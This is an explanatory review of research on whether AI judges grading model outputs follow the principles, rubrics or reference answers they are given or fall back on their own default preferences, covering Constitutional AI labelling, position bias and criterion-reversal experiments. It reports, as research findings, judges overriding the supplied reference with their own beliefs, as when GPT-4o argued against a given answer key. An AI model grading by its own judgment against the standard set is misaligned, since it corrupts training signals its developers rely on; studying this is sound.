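# Do AI judges follow the principles they are given or their own default preferences?

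## How AI judges produce preference labels, and how to test whether they follow the principle

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers also use language models to grade the output of other models, and a model used this way is called a *judge*. The judge receives a user's question, one or more responses, and usually a written standard, and it outputs a verdict. The standard can be a single *principle*, which states what should make one response better than another; a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria, sometimes with weights or score levels; or a *constitution*, which is a list of general principles by which an AI is to judge or behave.

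AI judges usually cost less than human graders. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of AI judges into measuring how well models perform, improving models during training, and building datasets. A written principle is attractive for all three because people can read it, argue about it and change it, but this only helps if the judge's verdict depends on the principle. The verdict may instead come from preferences the judge shows even when it is given no principle.

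### Three ways of asking for a verdict

A judge making a *pairwise choice* sees two responses to the same question and names the better one. The recorded choice is a *preference label*, which can serve as training or evaluation data. A judge giving a *numeric score* rates a single response on a scale, often from 1 to 5. A judge doing *pass-or-fail* grading decides whether a response meets each criterion, one at a time.

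*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites two well-known examples of judging by written criteria: G-Eval, which prompts a judge with criteria and evaluation steps, and HealthBench, where a judge checks medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), a study of teaching models to follow constitutional principles, combined two judging formats. Its main measure was pairwise choices by Claude Opus 4.8, but it also had the judge score responses on each principle separately, with a 1 or 2 counting as an explicit violation, to catch rare but serious breaches that a win rate would average away.

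Every format allows errors unrelated to the content of a response. A pairwise judge can favour whichever response comes first, a scoring judge can favour a particular number, and a yes-or-no judge can favour one word, which is easy to mistake for an opinion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether to act in a given situation, then reversed the question so that the same view required the opposite answer. Seven models stayed cautious under all three reversed wordings. Four others (three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B) switched from cautious to incautious under all three, so their apparent caution on the original wording was a bias toward one answer word.

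### How Constitutional AI turns a principle into a reward

The classic procedure for making preference labels from written principles is Constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic introduced in December 2022. It modified an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out RLHF in four steps. People rank model outputs by some criterion, and the designers aggregate the rankings. They use the result to build a *reward model*, a model that can score any output, and then train the language model towards outputs that score well. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept human labels for helpfulness but took all their labels for harmlessness from a judge. Their procedure ran as follows:

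1. The assistant model receives a prompt, here one meant to draw out harmful behaviour, and generates two responses.
2. The program picks one principle at random from a set of 16. One of them asks which response is less harmful and tells the judge to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The program assembles a multiple-choice question from the conversation, the principle and the two responses, which become options (A) and (B). A few solved examples go in front.
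4. The judge, in the basic version a pretrained model, does not write an opinion. The program reads off the probability that the judge assigns to "(A)" and to "(B)" as the next piece of text, and rescales the two so that they add up to 1. If (A) gets three times the probability of (B), the label is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.
5. The labels train the reward model. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 comparisons of this kind, one per prompt, together with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness.
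6. The assistant goes through reinforcement learning: it generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

In step 5 the reward model learns to give each response a score *r*. The usual formula for the probability that A beats B is σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. To match a label of 0.75, for example, A's score must be about 1.1 higher than B's.

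Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, who applied the same procedure to traits such as a stated desire for power, specify what the reward model sees: a question and one response at a time. The principle is not part of that input. So if the judge's own leaning shaped the label in step 4, the reward model learns that leaning exactly as it would learn the principle, and nothing in the data marks the difference. (What happens to the trained assistant when developers change the principles is a separate matter.)

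Some details of the procedure bear on how closely the labels follow the principle. Bai and colleagues got much better results from graded labels than from all-or-nothing ones. When they had the judge reason in writing before answering, its probabilities went close to 0 or 100 percent, so they clamped them to between 40 and 60 percent. They also found that drawing principles at random gave a more robust reward model than using one principle throughout. But many of the 16 principles were similar in meaning, so a judge that ignored which one it was given would have produced much the same labels, and nothing in the procedure would have revealed this.

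Whether this is a fault depends on the labeller's role. In the role Coyne calls extension, labellers answer as the designers would if they had the time, and the designers may overrule any label they think is wrong. Coyne is writing about human labellers, and also describes roles in which their independent judgment counts as evidence or carries some authority. An AI judge with a written principle in its prompt is most naturally seen as an extension of whoever wrote the principle, and in that role its own preferences are irrelevant, even when they are good.

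### Where default preferences come from

A *default preference* is what a judge prefers when it gets no principle, or only an instruction to pick the better response. *Default-following* is giving the verdict that matches the default preference when the supplied principle calls for a different one. The defaults that researchers usually report favour longer responses, more polished ones (lists, formatting, technical vocabulary), safer-sounding ones, and ones written by the judge or a related model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called the preference for longer responses "verbosity bias" and the preference for a judge's own responses "self-enhancement bias", though its data were too limited to settle whether judges favour their own answers.

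Models have some leanings before anyone trains them on preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten existing reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model ranked variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one ranked variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the underlying pretrained models, and again in reward models they trained themselves on identical data. They studied reward models rather than prompted judges, but prompted judges start from the same kind of base model.

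Training on human preferences makes models favor longer, more polished responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. Where only one response had list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The paper then tested reward models and judges on pairs that differed mainly in one feature. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. People also prefer structure, so this preference is not in itself a mistake, and on that feature the reward models stayed fairly close to human choices. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. However, *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models at increasing scale, found that the models relied heavily on style early in training and less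 with more data and larger models.

Safety training can also create default preferences. Bai and colleagues describe how their earlier crowdworkers, told to pick the more harmless response, rewarded evasive answers. The researchers think reward models trained on those labels learned to do the same. Surface features can also sway judges that classify content as safe or unsafe. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which simply adding an apology led such a judge to pass unsafe content as harmless. However, *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that length hardly affects safety verdicts, so a default on one task does not necessarily carry over to another.

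Judges may favour their own responses for some reason other than authorship. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes an explanation based on familiarity, in which judges favour text they find predictable, and a model finds its own output highly predictable. Such a judge would also favour responses it didn't write if they read like its own.

### Why agreement with a principle proves little

Suppose the principle is to prefer the more thorough response, and the judge correctly picks a response that is both more thorough and longer. A judge that prefers longer responses by default would have made the same choice with no principle in the prompt, or with one about politeness. Only pairs where the principle and the default favor different responses can show whether a judge is following the principle or its default.

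Judges are commonly validated by their agreement with each other or with people, but neither kind of agreement establishes that they follow the principle. Judges may agree with each other because they share the same defaults. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clearer rubrics raised the agreement among judges but did not bring them closer to people. People also depart from written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined a factuality scale whose top level required an answer to be entirely accurate. Human raters gave that level to 50 of 120 answers, and an automatic judge called Jev Choice gave it to 12 of 118. In two quoted cases, the raters had given the top level to answers containing errors that the language-model judges pointed out. A judge that applied the scale strictly would be scored down in those cases for disagreeing with the raters.

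We still need a test of whether the verdict changes when it should, because a judge that never changes its verdict is perfectly stable but useless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a judge to have two properties at once: *invariance*, the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and *sensitivity*, the share of meaningful edits that change it. A simple average of the two gives the same score to a judge that never changes its verdict (invariance 1, sensitivity 0) and one that changes it after every edit (invariance 0, sensitivity 1). When Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims so that they either stayed within their evidence or went beyond it, judges with an invariance of 0.945 had a sensitivity of only 0.319.

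They edited the text being judged and kept the criterion fixed. Testing whether a judge follows a principle requires the same two measurements, but with the responses fixed and the criterion changed. *Criterion sensitivity* is whether the verdict changes correctly when the criterion's meaning changes, and *criterion invariance* is whether it stays the same when only the wording changes.

### Tests that can tell the two apart

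The first step is to have the judge compare each pair of responses without a principle, as a baseline. This shows which response the judge prefers by default, and therefore on which pairs a given principle favors the other response.

The most direct test of a judge's sensitivity to a principle is to reverse the principle, for example from "prefer the shorter response" to "prefer the longer response", and keep the responses the same. The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that reverse. If every pair really differs on the criterion, a perfect judge reverses every verdict. But a low flip rate does not establish a default preference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed criteria and also ran a control experiment, which kept each criterion fixed and replaced a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,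 changed its pass-or-fail verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Another model wrote the responses, so some pairs may not have been true opposites. But a judge that misses this many changes in the response can be expected to miss reversed criteria too, even if it has no default preference.

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning tests whether a judge's answers depend on the wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges each item twice in each of two wordings, then subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself on the same wording from its disagreement across wordings. By this measure, rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. When they chose the better of two responses, it lowered agreement by 4.5 points, which fell short of the study's threshold for a meaningful effect after accounting for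 similar behavior among models from the same vendor. Wording is therefore a serious problem for ratings but a modest one for pairwise choices. An earlier version of the benchmark was withdrawn partly because one of its templates accidentally inverted the meaning of the answers, which made judges that understood the question look unstable.

The repeat run matters because judges' ratings vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed only the numbers on a rating scale, so that 1 meant "Excellent" instead of 5, and converted the scores back. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 gave the same rating under both scales at similar rates, 80.8% and 81.9% of the time. But in two identical runs, Gemma gave the same rating 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement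 by about 17 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement between identical runs ranged from 64.3% to 97.7%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that subtracting the noise works less well when a judge's ratings already vary between identical runs, because rewording has little agreement left to reduce. In their data, identical runs of one DeepSeek model agreed on only 63% of coherence ratings, and rewording barely lowered that figure. Identical runs of Llama3-8b agreed on every rating, but rewording lowered agreement by 33 points. The two models' raw agreement across wordings was nearly the same, at 63% and 67%. The researchers do not interpret any result where agreement between identical runs falls below 90%.

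Swapping the order of the two responses catches *position bias*, a tendency to choose a response because of where it appears in the prompt. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports a mild case, in which the judge favoured the first item in about 60% of comparisons during a training run. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, showed judges 60 pairs of differently worded responses of equal quality, in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B had a much stronger bias, choosing the same position both times in 58 pairs and the same response in only 2. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same position in 32 pairs and the same response in 27, and called a tie in one order only for the remaining pair. If the pairs had been shown in only one order, each judge would have seemed to have a firm preference on at least 59 of the 60 pairs. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that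 rearranging the options is a simple remedy.

Each way of deciding produces a different pattern of results across the tests. The table assumes that the judge must choose one of two responses and that the principle and the judge's default preferences favor different ones.

| How the judge decides | Repeat run | Principle reworded | Principle reversed | Order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the principle | Same verdict | Same verdict | Verdict flips | Same response wins |
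| By its default preference | Same verdict | Same verdict | No flip | Same response wins |
| By position | Same verdict | Same verdict | No flip | Other response wins |
| At random | Same half the time | Same half the time | Flips half the time | Same response wins half the time |

Real judges mix these behaviors. Raw flip rates can mislead, because a judge that answers at random (bottom row) flips on 50% of pairs and so scores higher than one that consistently follows its own defaults. A flip rate of 100% is also not always the right target, because a judge that follows the principle but makes independent random errors on 10% of verdicts will flip on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). The same judge will contradict itself on 18% of pairs when the comparison is repeated unchanged.

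### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 100 pairs, each with a long and a short response. With no principle, the judge picks the short response 20 times. With the principle "prefer the shorter response", it picks the short one 45 times. It could have moved by 80 verdicts and it moved by 25:

(45 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 25/80 = 31%

The *share of possible movement* is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₀), where *p*₀ is the share of verdicts that match the principle when the judge does not see it, and *p*₁ is the share that match when it does. Zero means the principle made no net difference, and 1 means the judge now follows it in every verdict. The baseline matters because judges with the same final score can have moved by different amounts. A judge that went from 40% to 45%, for example, moved only 8% of the way.

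The flip rate gives a different number for the same behaviour. If this judge picks the long response in all 100 pairs under the opposite principle, 45 verdicts flip, including the 20 pairs in which it already picked the short response by default. The 31% is also imprecise because the sample is small. With 100 pairs, sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 16% to 44% (treating the two runs as independent). If the judge had picked the short response in 95 pairs by default, a change of two verdicts would have counted as 40% of the possible change.

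Position bias could produce every number in the example, including the remaining 55 long verdicts, without any default preference for length. Suppose the short response came first in only 20 of the 100 pairs, and the judge picks whichever response comes first unless the principle changes its choice. Without the principle, it picks the short response 20 times. With the principle, it keeps those 20 and switches to the short response in 25 of the other 80 pairs, for a total of 45. The withdrawn version of JudgeSense was even more lopsided. It put the correct answer first in every pairwise item, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. If the researcher shows every pair in both orders, the hypothetical judge picks the short response exactly half the time without the principle, so it no longer appears to prefer long responses.

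Random guessing can explain the 45 just as well. A judge that has no preference about length and guesses will pick the short response about 50 times in 100, give or take 5, so the run with the principle can't rule out guessing on its own. The judge was not guessing in the baseline run, because it picked the short response only 20 times. But the added instruction may have made it guess, and then its default for length did not decide the 55 verdicts for the long response. Repeating the run with the principle would distinguish the two explanations, because a guessing judge gives the same verdict on only about half the pairs, while a judge that follows its default picks the long response in the same 55 pairs again.

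## Experiments that reverse the criterion or replace the reference answer

Reversing a criterion, or replacing the reference answer a judge must grade against, tests whether the judge's verdict follows the text in the prompt or depends on something else. Three research groups ran such experiments in 2026. Their judges ranged from almost never following the changed text to almost always following it, and much of that variation seems to come from how each experiment asked for the verdict. A fourth group renumbered rating scales without changing what any level meant, so a judge that follows the text should have placed every response at the same level as before.

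### Reversed criteria for medical answers

Bagaria and colleagues sampled 1,000 medical conversations and their grading criteria from HealthBench, and took responses from two small models, Google's Gemma-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral-7B rewrote each criterion to demand the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, graded each response pass or fail under both versions. A response that meets a criterion should fail the opposite one, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% of verdicts flipped for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's.

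The judge mostly answered "fail", whether it was given the criterion or its opposite. It failed the response under both versions in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases, and passed it under both in only 0.8% and 3.1%, respectively. These counts suggest that the judge tended to fail responses in general, rather than that it had a fixed opinion of each response and disregarded the criterion.

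The flips reveal very little, because they are about as frequent as they would be if the verdicts under the two versions of the criteria were unrelated. With Gemma's responses, the judge gave 133 passes under one version and 51 under the other. Unrelated verdicts with those pass rates would differ in about 17.0% of cases, and the observed figure is 16.8%. For Llama's responses, the expected figure is 32.7% and the observed figure is 32.2%. A judge that applied the criteria would flip much more often, while one that graded by its general opinion of the response would flip less often, because the responses it liked would tend to pass under both versions. The totals show neither tendency, although both could be present on different items and cancel out.

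The control experiment with reversed responses also suggests general insensitivity. The judge changed 37.7% of its verdicts correctly, but it changed another 17.8% the wrong way, failing the response that Mistral-7B wrote to satisfy the criterion and passing the one written to violate it. The judge passed 59% of the satisfying responses and 40% of the violating ones, so it was poor at telling them apart.

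The test may be partly at fault. A response that never mentions a dose fails both a criterion that asks for the correct dose and one that asks for an incorrect dose. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the criteria were opposites, but that check doesn't rule out such cases. They also ran the models at a setting that lets outputs vary, without a repeat run to measure how much the judge's verdicts varied when nothing else changed.

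The wording of a criterion may also have affected the judge's verdicts. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the criterion alone, without the response. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Differences in how hard the criteria are to meet explain part of this accuracy. But words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria that received failing verdicts, and reversing a criterion often adds such a word.

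HealthBench already contains criteria that describe something undesirable and carry negative points. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training with error-prone graders, includes a grading prompt that explicitly covers these criteria. The judge must report whether the response meets the criterion, not whether the response is good. A judge that misses this distinction will say that a bad response doesn't meet a criterion, even when the criterion describes that response's faults.

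### Two true biographies and a rubric that picks the winner

*When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence* (Uyar, 2026) avoids doubtful opposites by building the responses and the criteria together. Each pair consists of two short biographies of the same person. Both are true, so the judge cannot choose between them on accuracy. They give the same occupation, but each adds a different fact, such as an award or a field of work. For example, one biography of Loretta Graziano Breuning gives her field as happiness and the other gives it as management. A rubric gives more weight to one of the two facts, and this weighting alone determines which biography should win.

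Each pair of biographies has a *criterion family* of four rubrics: a base version, two rewordings with the same meaning, and one that reverses the weights and therefore the winner. Uyar showed the biographies in both orders under each rubric, averaged the log-probabilities the judge gave each biography's label, and counted the biography with the higher average as the judge's choice. *Base accuracy* is the share of families in which the judge picks the right winner under the base rubric, and *whole-family accuracy* is the share in which it does so under all four. A judge that ignored the rubric and always picked the same biography in a pair could have high base accuracy, but its whole-family accuracy would be zero.

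Uyar tested two judges on 600 families each, using a standard prompt and one with a more forceful instruction to follow the criterion.

| Judge and prompt | Base accuracy | Whole-family accuracy | Verdict depends on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, standard | 0.783 | 0.498 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, strict | 0.863 | 0.670 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 0.727 | 0.217 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strict | 0.577 | 0.132 | 99.8% |

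Judged only by their base verdicts under the standard prompt, the two judges look nearly equal. Whole-family accuracy is lower partly because all four verdicts must be right. A judge with an independent 78.3% chance of getting each verdict right would get all four right in only 38% of families, so Qwen's 49.8% is higher than independent verdicts would produce. The same calculation for Llama gives 28%, which is more than it achieved.

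Both judges reacted too little when the criterion's meaning changed. Of the families where Qwen got the base verdict right, it also picked the right winner after the reversal in 74.0% and stayed right under both rewordings in 89.6%. The figures for Llama were 42.9% and 77.5%. Judges that followed their own default preferences would produce this pattern, but Uyar traced most of the failures to the order of the biographies.

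Llama picked whichever biography came first in 92% of prompts. Uyar also examined 50 failures by each judge and attributed 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's to order. Another 15 of Qwen's and 3 of Llama's were clear failures to apply the rubric, and the rest were ties. Uyar counted failures that showed both problems as order effects, which biases these counts towards order. Order also doesn't explain all of Qwen's failures, because in the 184 families where its verdicts never depended on order, its whole-family accuracy was still 21.7 points below its base accuracy. Uyar concludes that the evidence does not support the broad claim that judges mostly ignore criteria in favour of their own beliefs. For these biographies that seems right, at least for Llama.

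The stricter prompt raised Qwen's whole-family accuracy by 17 points, though it stayed well below Qwen's base accuracy. Llama did worse with the stricter prompt. It chose the first biography in 99.4% of prompts and lost accuracy under the base rubric as well. Telling a judge to follow the rubric seems to help little if the judge cannot compare two similar responses consistently.

Uyar also built 600 test families in which the criterion was an answer key and the reversed version named a false answer. Both judges got every base verdict right, and whole-family accuracy was 0.983 for Qwen and 0.972 for Llama. In some of the 27 failures among the 1,200 tests, the judge clearly followed its default. Asked about the currency of São Tomé and Príncipe, Qwen chose the correct answer, the dobra, in both orders even when the key named the Eastern Caribbean dollar. But Uyar classed only about 11 of the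 27 as plain failures to follow the key. The stricter prompt removed all 10 of Qwen's failures but only about 2 of Llama's 17, and it lowered Llama's base accuracy by 2 points.

### Replacing the reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, also replaced correct answers with false ones. Their thirteen judges included much stronger models than Uyar's but failed far more often. Each judge saw a question and had to grade one candidate answer against a *reference answer* (the official answer).

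For each question, Lee and colleagues prepared two reference answers, the original and a false replacement, and a candidate answer matching each. In each of the four resulting combinations, the judge should accept the candidate only if it matches the reference, regardless of which answer is true. In a *random swap*, the replacement was an answer of the same type from another question in the same dataset. For example, one person's name replaced another's. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that somebody might really give. Lee and colleagues kept only the swaps that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge.

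The largest failures came from random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last two columns of the table give results under the false reference, and a judge that followed the reference would score 100% in both.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepts the matching false answer | Rejects the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
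| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o's 49.8% came from rejecting almost every answer when the reference was false, rather than from random guessing. A judge that graded by its own knowledge would have accepted the true answer and rejected the false one, scoring close to zero in both of the last two columns. GPT-4o behaved more as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to grading by its own knowledge, since it accepted the true answer against the reference in 77% of cases. In training, GPT-4o's kind of error would leave every answer without a reward, while Qwen-2.5-72B's would reward the answer that the reference rules out.

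This breakdown may also explain why Uyar's judges followed false keys so well. They had to choose between two answers, so they could not reject both. A judge that tends not to mark a false answer correct may still rank it above an answer that doesn't match the key. However, the two studies used different questions and mostly different models, and nobody has yet compared the formats on the same items.

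#### Is the judge's own knowledge responsible?

Random swaps can produce absurd reference answers. One named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, which a careful human grader might take for a clerical error. Lee and colleagues reply that the judge's job is to grade against the reference it gets, and the grading prompt does ask for that. But accuracy fell much less when the swaps were plausible. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell by 22 points with plausible swaps, compared with 49 with random ones. On PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions, Llama-3.3-70B lost 13.5 points with random swaps and 0.2 with plausible ones.

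To test whether conflicting knowledge caused the failures, Lee and colleagues found questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, then used the judge's answer as the replacement reference. The format stayed the same. On NQ-Open, a general question-answering dataset, the gap between accuracy under the original and the replaced reference nearly disappeared. The judges could evidently match answers to a substituted reference, so a general inability to follow the format does not explain the failures.

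The control is imperfect because the judge disagreed with the *original* reference on these questions. If judges always put their own answer first, accuracy under the original reference should have dropped and the gap should have reversed. Instead the gap was near zero, which suggests that the disagreements were mild. The judge had answered these questions incorrectly according to the official reference, so it may have had little confidence in its own answers. Some disagreements were also little more than differences in wording. In one example, the reference for a word meaning the separation of church and state was "separationism", and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism".

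Other results support this explanation. Every judge had a larger gap when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Gaps were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. This is encouraging for the common case in which the reference is more recent than the judge's training data. The most direct evidence comes from written reasoning. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which GPT-4o graded correctly without explaining itself but incorrectly when it had to reason first. In all 50, GPT-4o used outside knowledge to argue against the reference. In the Mowgli case, it stated that the reference was wrong, named Shere Khan as the right answer, and marked the candidate answer that matched the reference incorrect.

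#### Do stronger judges do better?

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not remove the problem. Their data support this if capacity means model size and the model answers without a reasoning mode. On NQ-Open with random swaps, Qwen-2.5-32B lost 30.4 points and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B lost 23.7.

The results for GPT-5 and the reasoning versions of Qwen-3 count against any broader version of the claim. GPT-5's largest loss across four datasets and both kinds of swap was 2.8 points. On SciQ, reasoning cut the 30B Qwen-3 model's loss from 49.3 points to 13.8, but the 4B model's only from 44.3 to 40.0, so the larger reasoning model did much better. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause, but it dates from August 2025 and is the closest of the thirteen models to the judges in use today.

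*Task Matters* (2025) takes the opposite view and warns that the newest models may be worse. Its evidence about judges comes from GPT-4o grading 50 answers. GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans. One question asked whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". GPT-4o rejected an answer that agreed with the reference but also recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and it called the advice harmful. The rejection could reflect a preference for safe responses as much as a factual belief.

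The warning about newer models is based on GPT-5.2, which the study tested only on answering questions. When told to rely on a passage alone, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate if the passage made implausible claims that contradicted the model's knowledge than if the passage agreed with that knowledge. Answering from a false passage resembles grading against a false reference, but Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 on grading directly, so their result should carry more weight.

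#### Stricter instructions

Lee and colleagues tried to reduce GPT-4o's loss with different prompts. In the most explicit one, they warned the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to use only the reference. On SciQ with random swaps, this prompt reduced the loss from 48.7 points to 34.1. In the same test, worked examples of false references left the loss nearly unchanged at 49.2. Step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2, and a majority vote over several such answers hardly changed that.

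With plausible swaps, reasoning on request had the opposite effect and reduced the loss on all four datasets, including from 10.9 points to 2.3 on PopQA. Asking GPT-4o to reason therefore seems to help it match answers, but also to let it object when the reference is absurd. Reasoning on request differs from the reasoning modes of Qwen-3 and GPT-5, which developers train into the models, so results for one do not necessarily apply to the other.

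An older grading template from other research produced a loss of 74.3 points on the same SciQ test. The measured effect for the same judge and dataset therefore ranges from 34 to 74 points depending on the prompt.

### Renumbered rating scales

Kim and colleagues test criterion invariance by reversing the rating scale so that 1 means "Excellent". The scores should match those given on the original scale once they are converted back.

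Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale lowered agreement below that of two identical runs in 34 of 35 combinations, and the loss was more than 2 percentage points in 30. GPT-4o-mini had the largest loss on news summaries, 24.9 points. GPT-5.4 lost only about 4 points on news summaries but 15.5 on a benchmark with a ten-point scale. Greater size again did not reduce the loss, as the 122B version of Qwen3.5 lost more than the 27B version on four of the five benchmarks.

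A judge may rely by default on the usual meaning of high numbers, which can easily be mistaken for a preference about the responses. Suppose a researcher reverses a rubric by changing "5 = very concise" to "5 = very detailed". A judge that tends to give good responses high numbers may barely change its ratings, even if it has no preference about length. Keeping the numbers and their order fixed doesn't solve this, since the high end of the scale now means something else. Asking the judge to choose between two responses avoids the problem.

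The losses also depended on the type of criterion. On the news summaries, six of the seven judges lost least on factual consistency, which they could check against the source article, and most on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are steadier when they have something external to check against. On another benchmark, safety was among the worst-affected qualities, although its criteria are fairly explicit.

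Reversing the scale can change the final ranking of models. On one benchmark, it led two of the seven judges to put a different system first. Averaging the ratings from both scales improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, though any average of two ratings tends to be less noisy than a single rating. When Kim and colleagues compared this mixed average with averages of two ratings on the same scale, it did not clearly beat both same-scale averages in any of 20 combinations.

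### Asking for the worse response

A simpler reversal keeps the same standard of quality but asks the judge to pick the worse answer. Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, called this *goal-reversed prompting*. They tested it on JudgeBench, which contains pairs of answers in which one is objectively better, and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge gave it with the answers shown in both orders. On 350 pairs, asking for the worse answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.7% to 66.2%, Claude-3.5-Sonnet's from 60.0% to 66.0%, and Gemini-1.5-Pro's from 57.1% to 59.4%.

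The gains do not show that the judges followed the instruction to name the worse answer. A judge that found answer A worse had to write "B>A", which ordinarily means that B is better. A judge that overlooked the reversal and wrote the usual label for the answer it rated higher would therefore have scored as well as before. The gains suggest that the new wording had some effect, and Song and colleagues attribute part of them to fewer contradictions between the two orders. A neutral label, such as the letter of the worse answer, would have settled whether the judges followed the reversed instruction. With such a label, accuracy should have fallen sharply if they had ignored the word "worse".

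Models sometimes fail at this sort of reversal for reasons unrelated to preference. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked six models which of several candidate answers to a question were correct, and then which were incorrect. In one example, GPT-4 chose option C as the correct answer and then listed C, D and E as incorrect. On a scale from 0 (the two replies agree perfectly) to 100 (they have nothing in common), GPT-4 averaged 40 and Llama-3-8B about 80.

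A default preference doesn't explain why a model would call the same option both correct and incorrect. Ahn and Yin point to trouble with negation. Models that made more errors on a separate negation test also contradicted themselves more (a correlation of 0.67, though with only six models). GPT-4 contradicted itself less when reminded that incorrect options are the ones that differ from the correct ones. Trouble with negation could also have affected the medical experiment by Bagaria and colleagues, where a 7B judge had to grade against criteria that another small model had reversed.

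### What a reversal can establish

If reversing the criterion correctly changes the verdict far more often than noise would, the criterion's text must have influenced the judge, because nothing else in the prompt changed. A verdict that stays the same may be caused by position bias, a tendency to answer "fail", trouble with negation or a real default preference.

Of the experiments above, only the one by Lee and colleagues measured each judge's default, by asking which answers it believed before asking it to grade. Neither Uyar nor Bagaria and colleagues asked for a verdict without the criterion, so their results cannot show how much the criterion changed a judge's verdicts.

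The response format also limits what these experiments can show. When a judge must choose between two answers, the experimenter can't tell whether it would have preferred to reject both. With pass-or-fail grading, a "fail" can result from any kind of confusion on the judge's part. To learn how a judge will behave in training, an experimenter needs to test it in the format that the training uses.

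Reversing a criterion also creates strange standards that hardly anyone would write, such as a rubric that rewards an incorrect dose. A judge may resist such a rubric yet follow one that asks for something unusual but sensible. Judges do follow milder changes more closely. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), moving from a strict safety policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and at least 99% of those changes were in the expected direction. Judges can still resist sensible criteria to some extent. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) found that Qwen3 judges could apply criteria that favoured the less popular of two responses, but less accurately than criteria that agreed with the majority.

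## Experiments that set a constitution or safety policy against the judge's own values

A constitution or safety policy can conflict with a judge's values, for instance by rewarding the less helpful response or by declaring self-harm content acceptable. These conflicts probably matter more in practice than those between a false reference answer and the judge's factual knowledge. Few developers want a judge to grade against a false answer, but many have rules about sensitive content that differ from those of the company that trained the judge.

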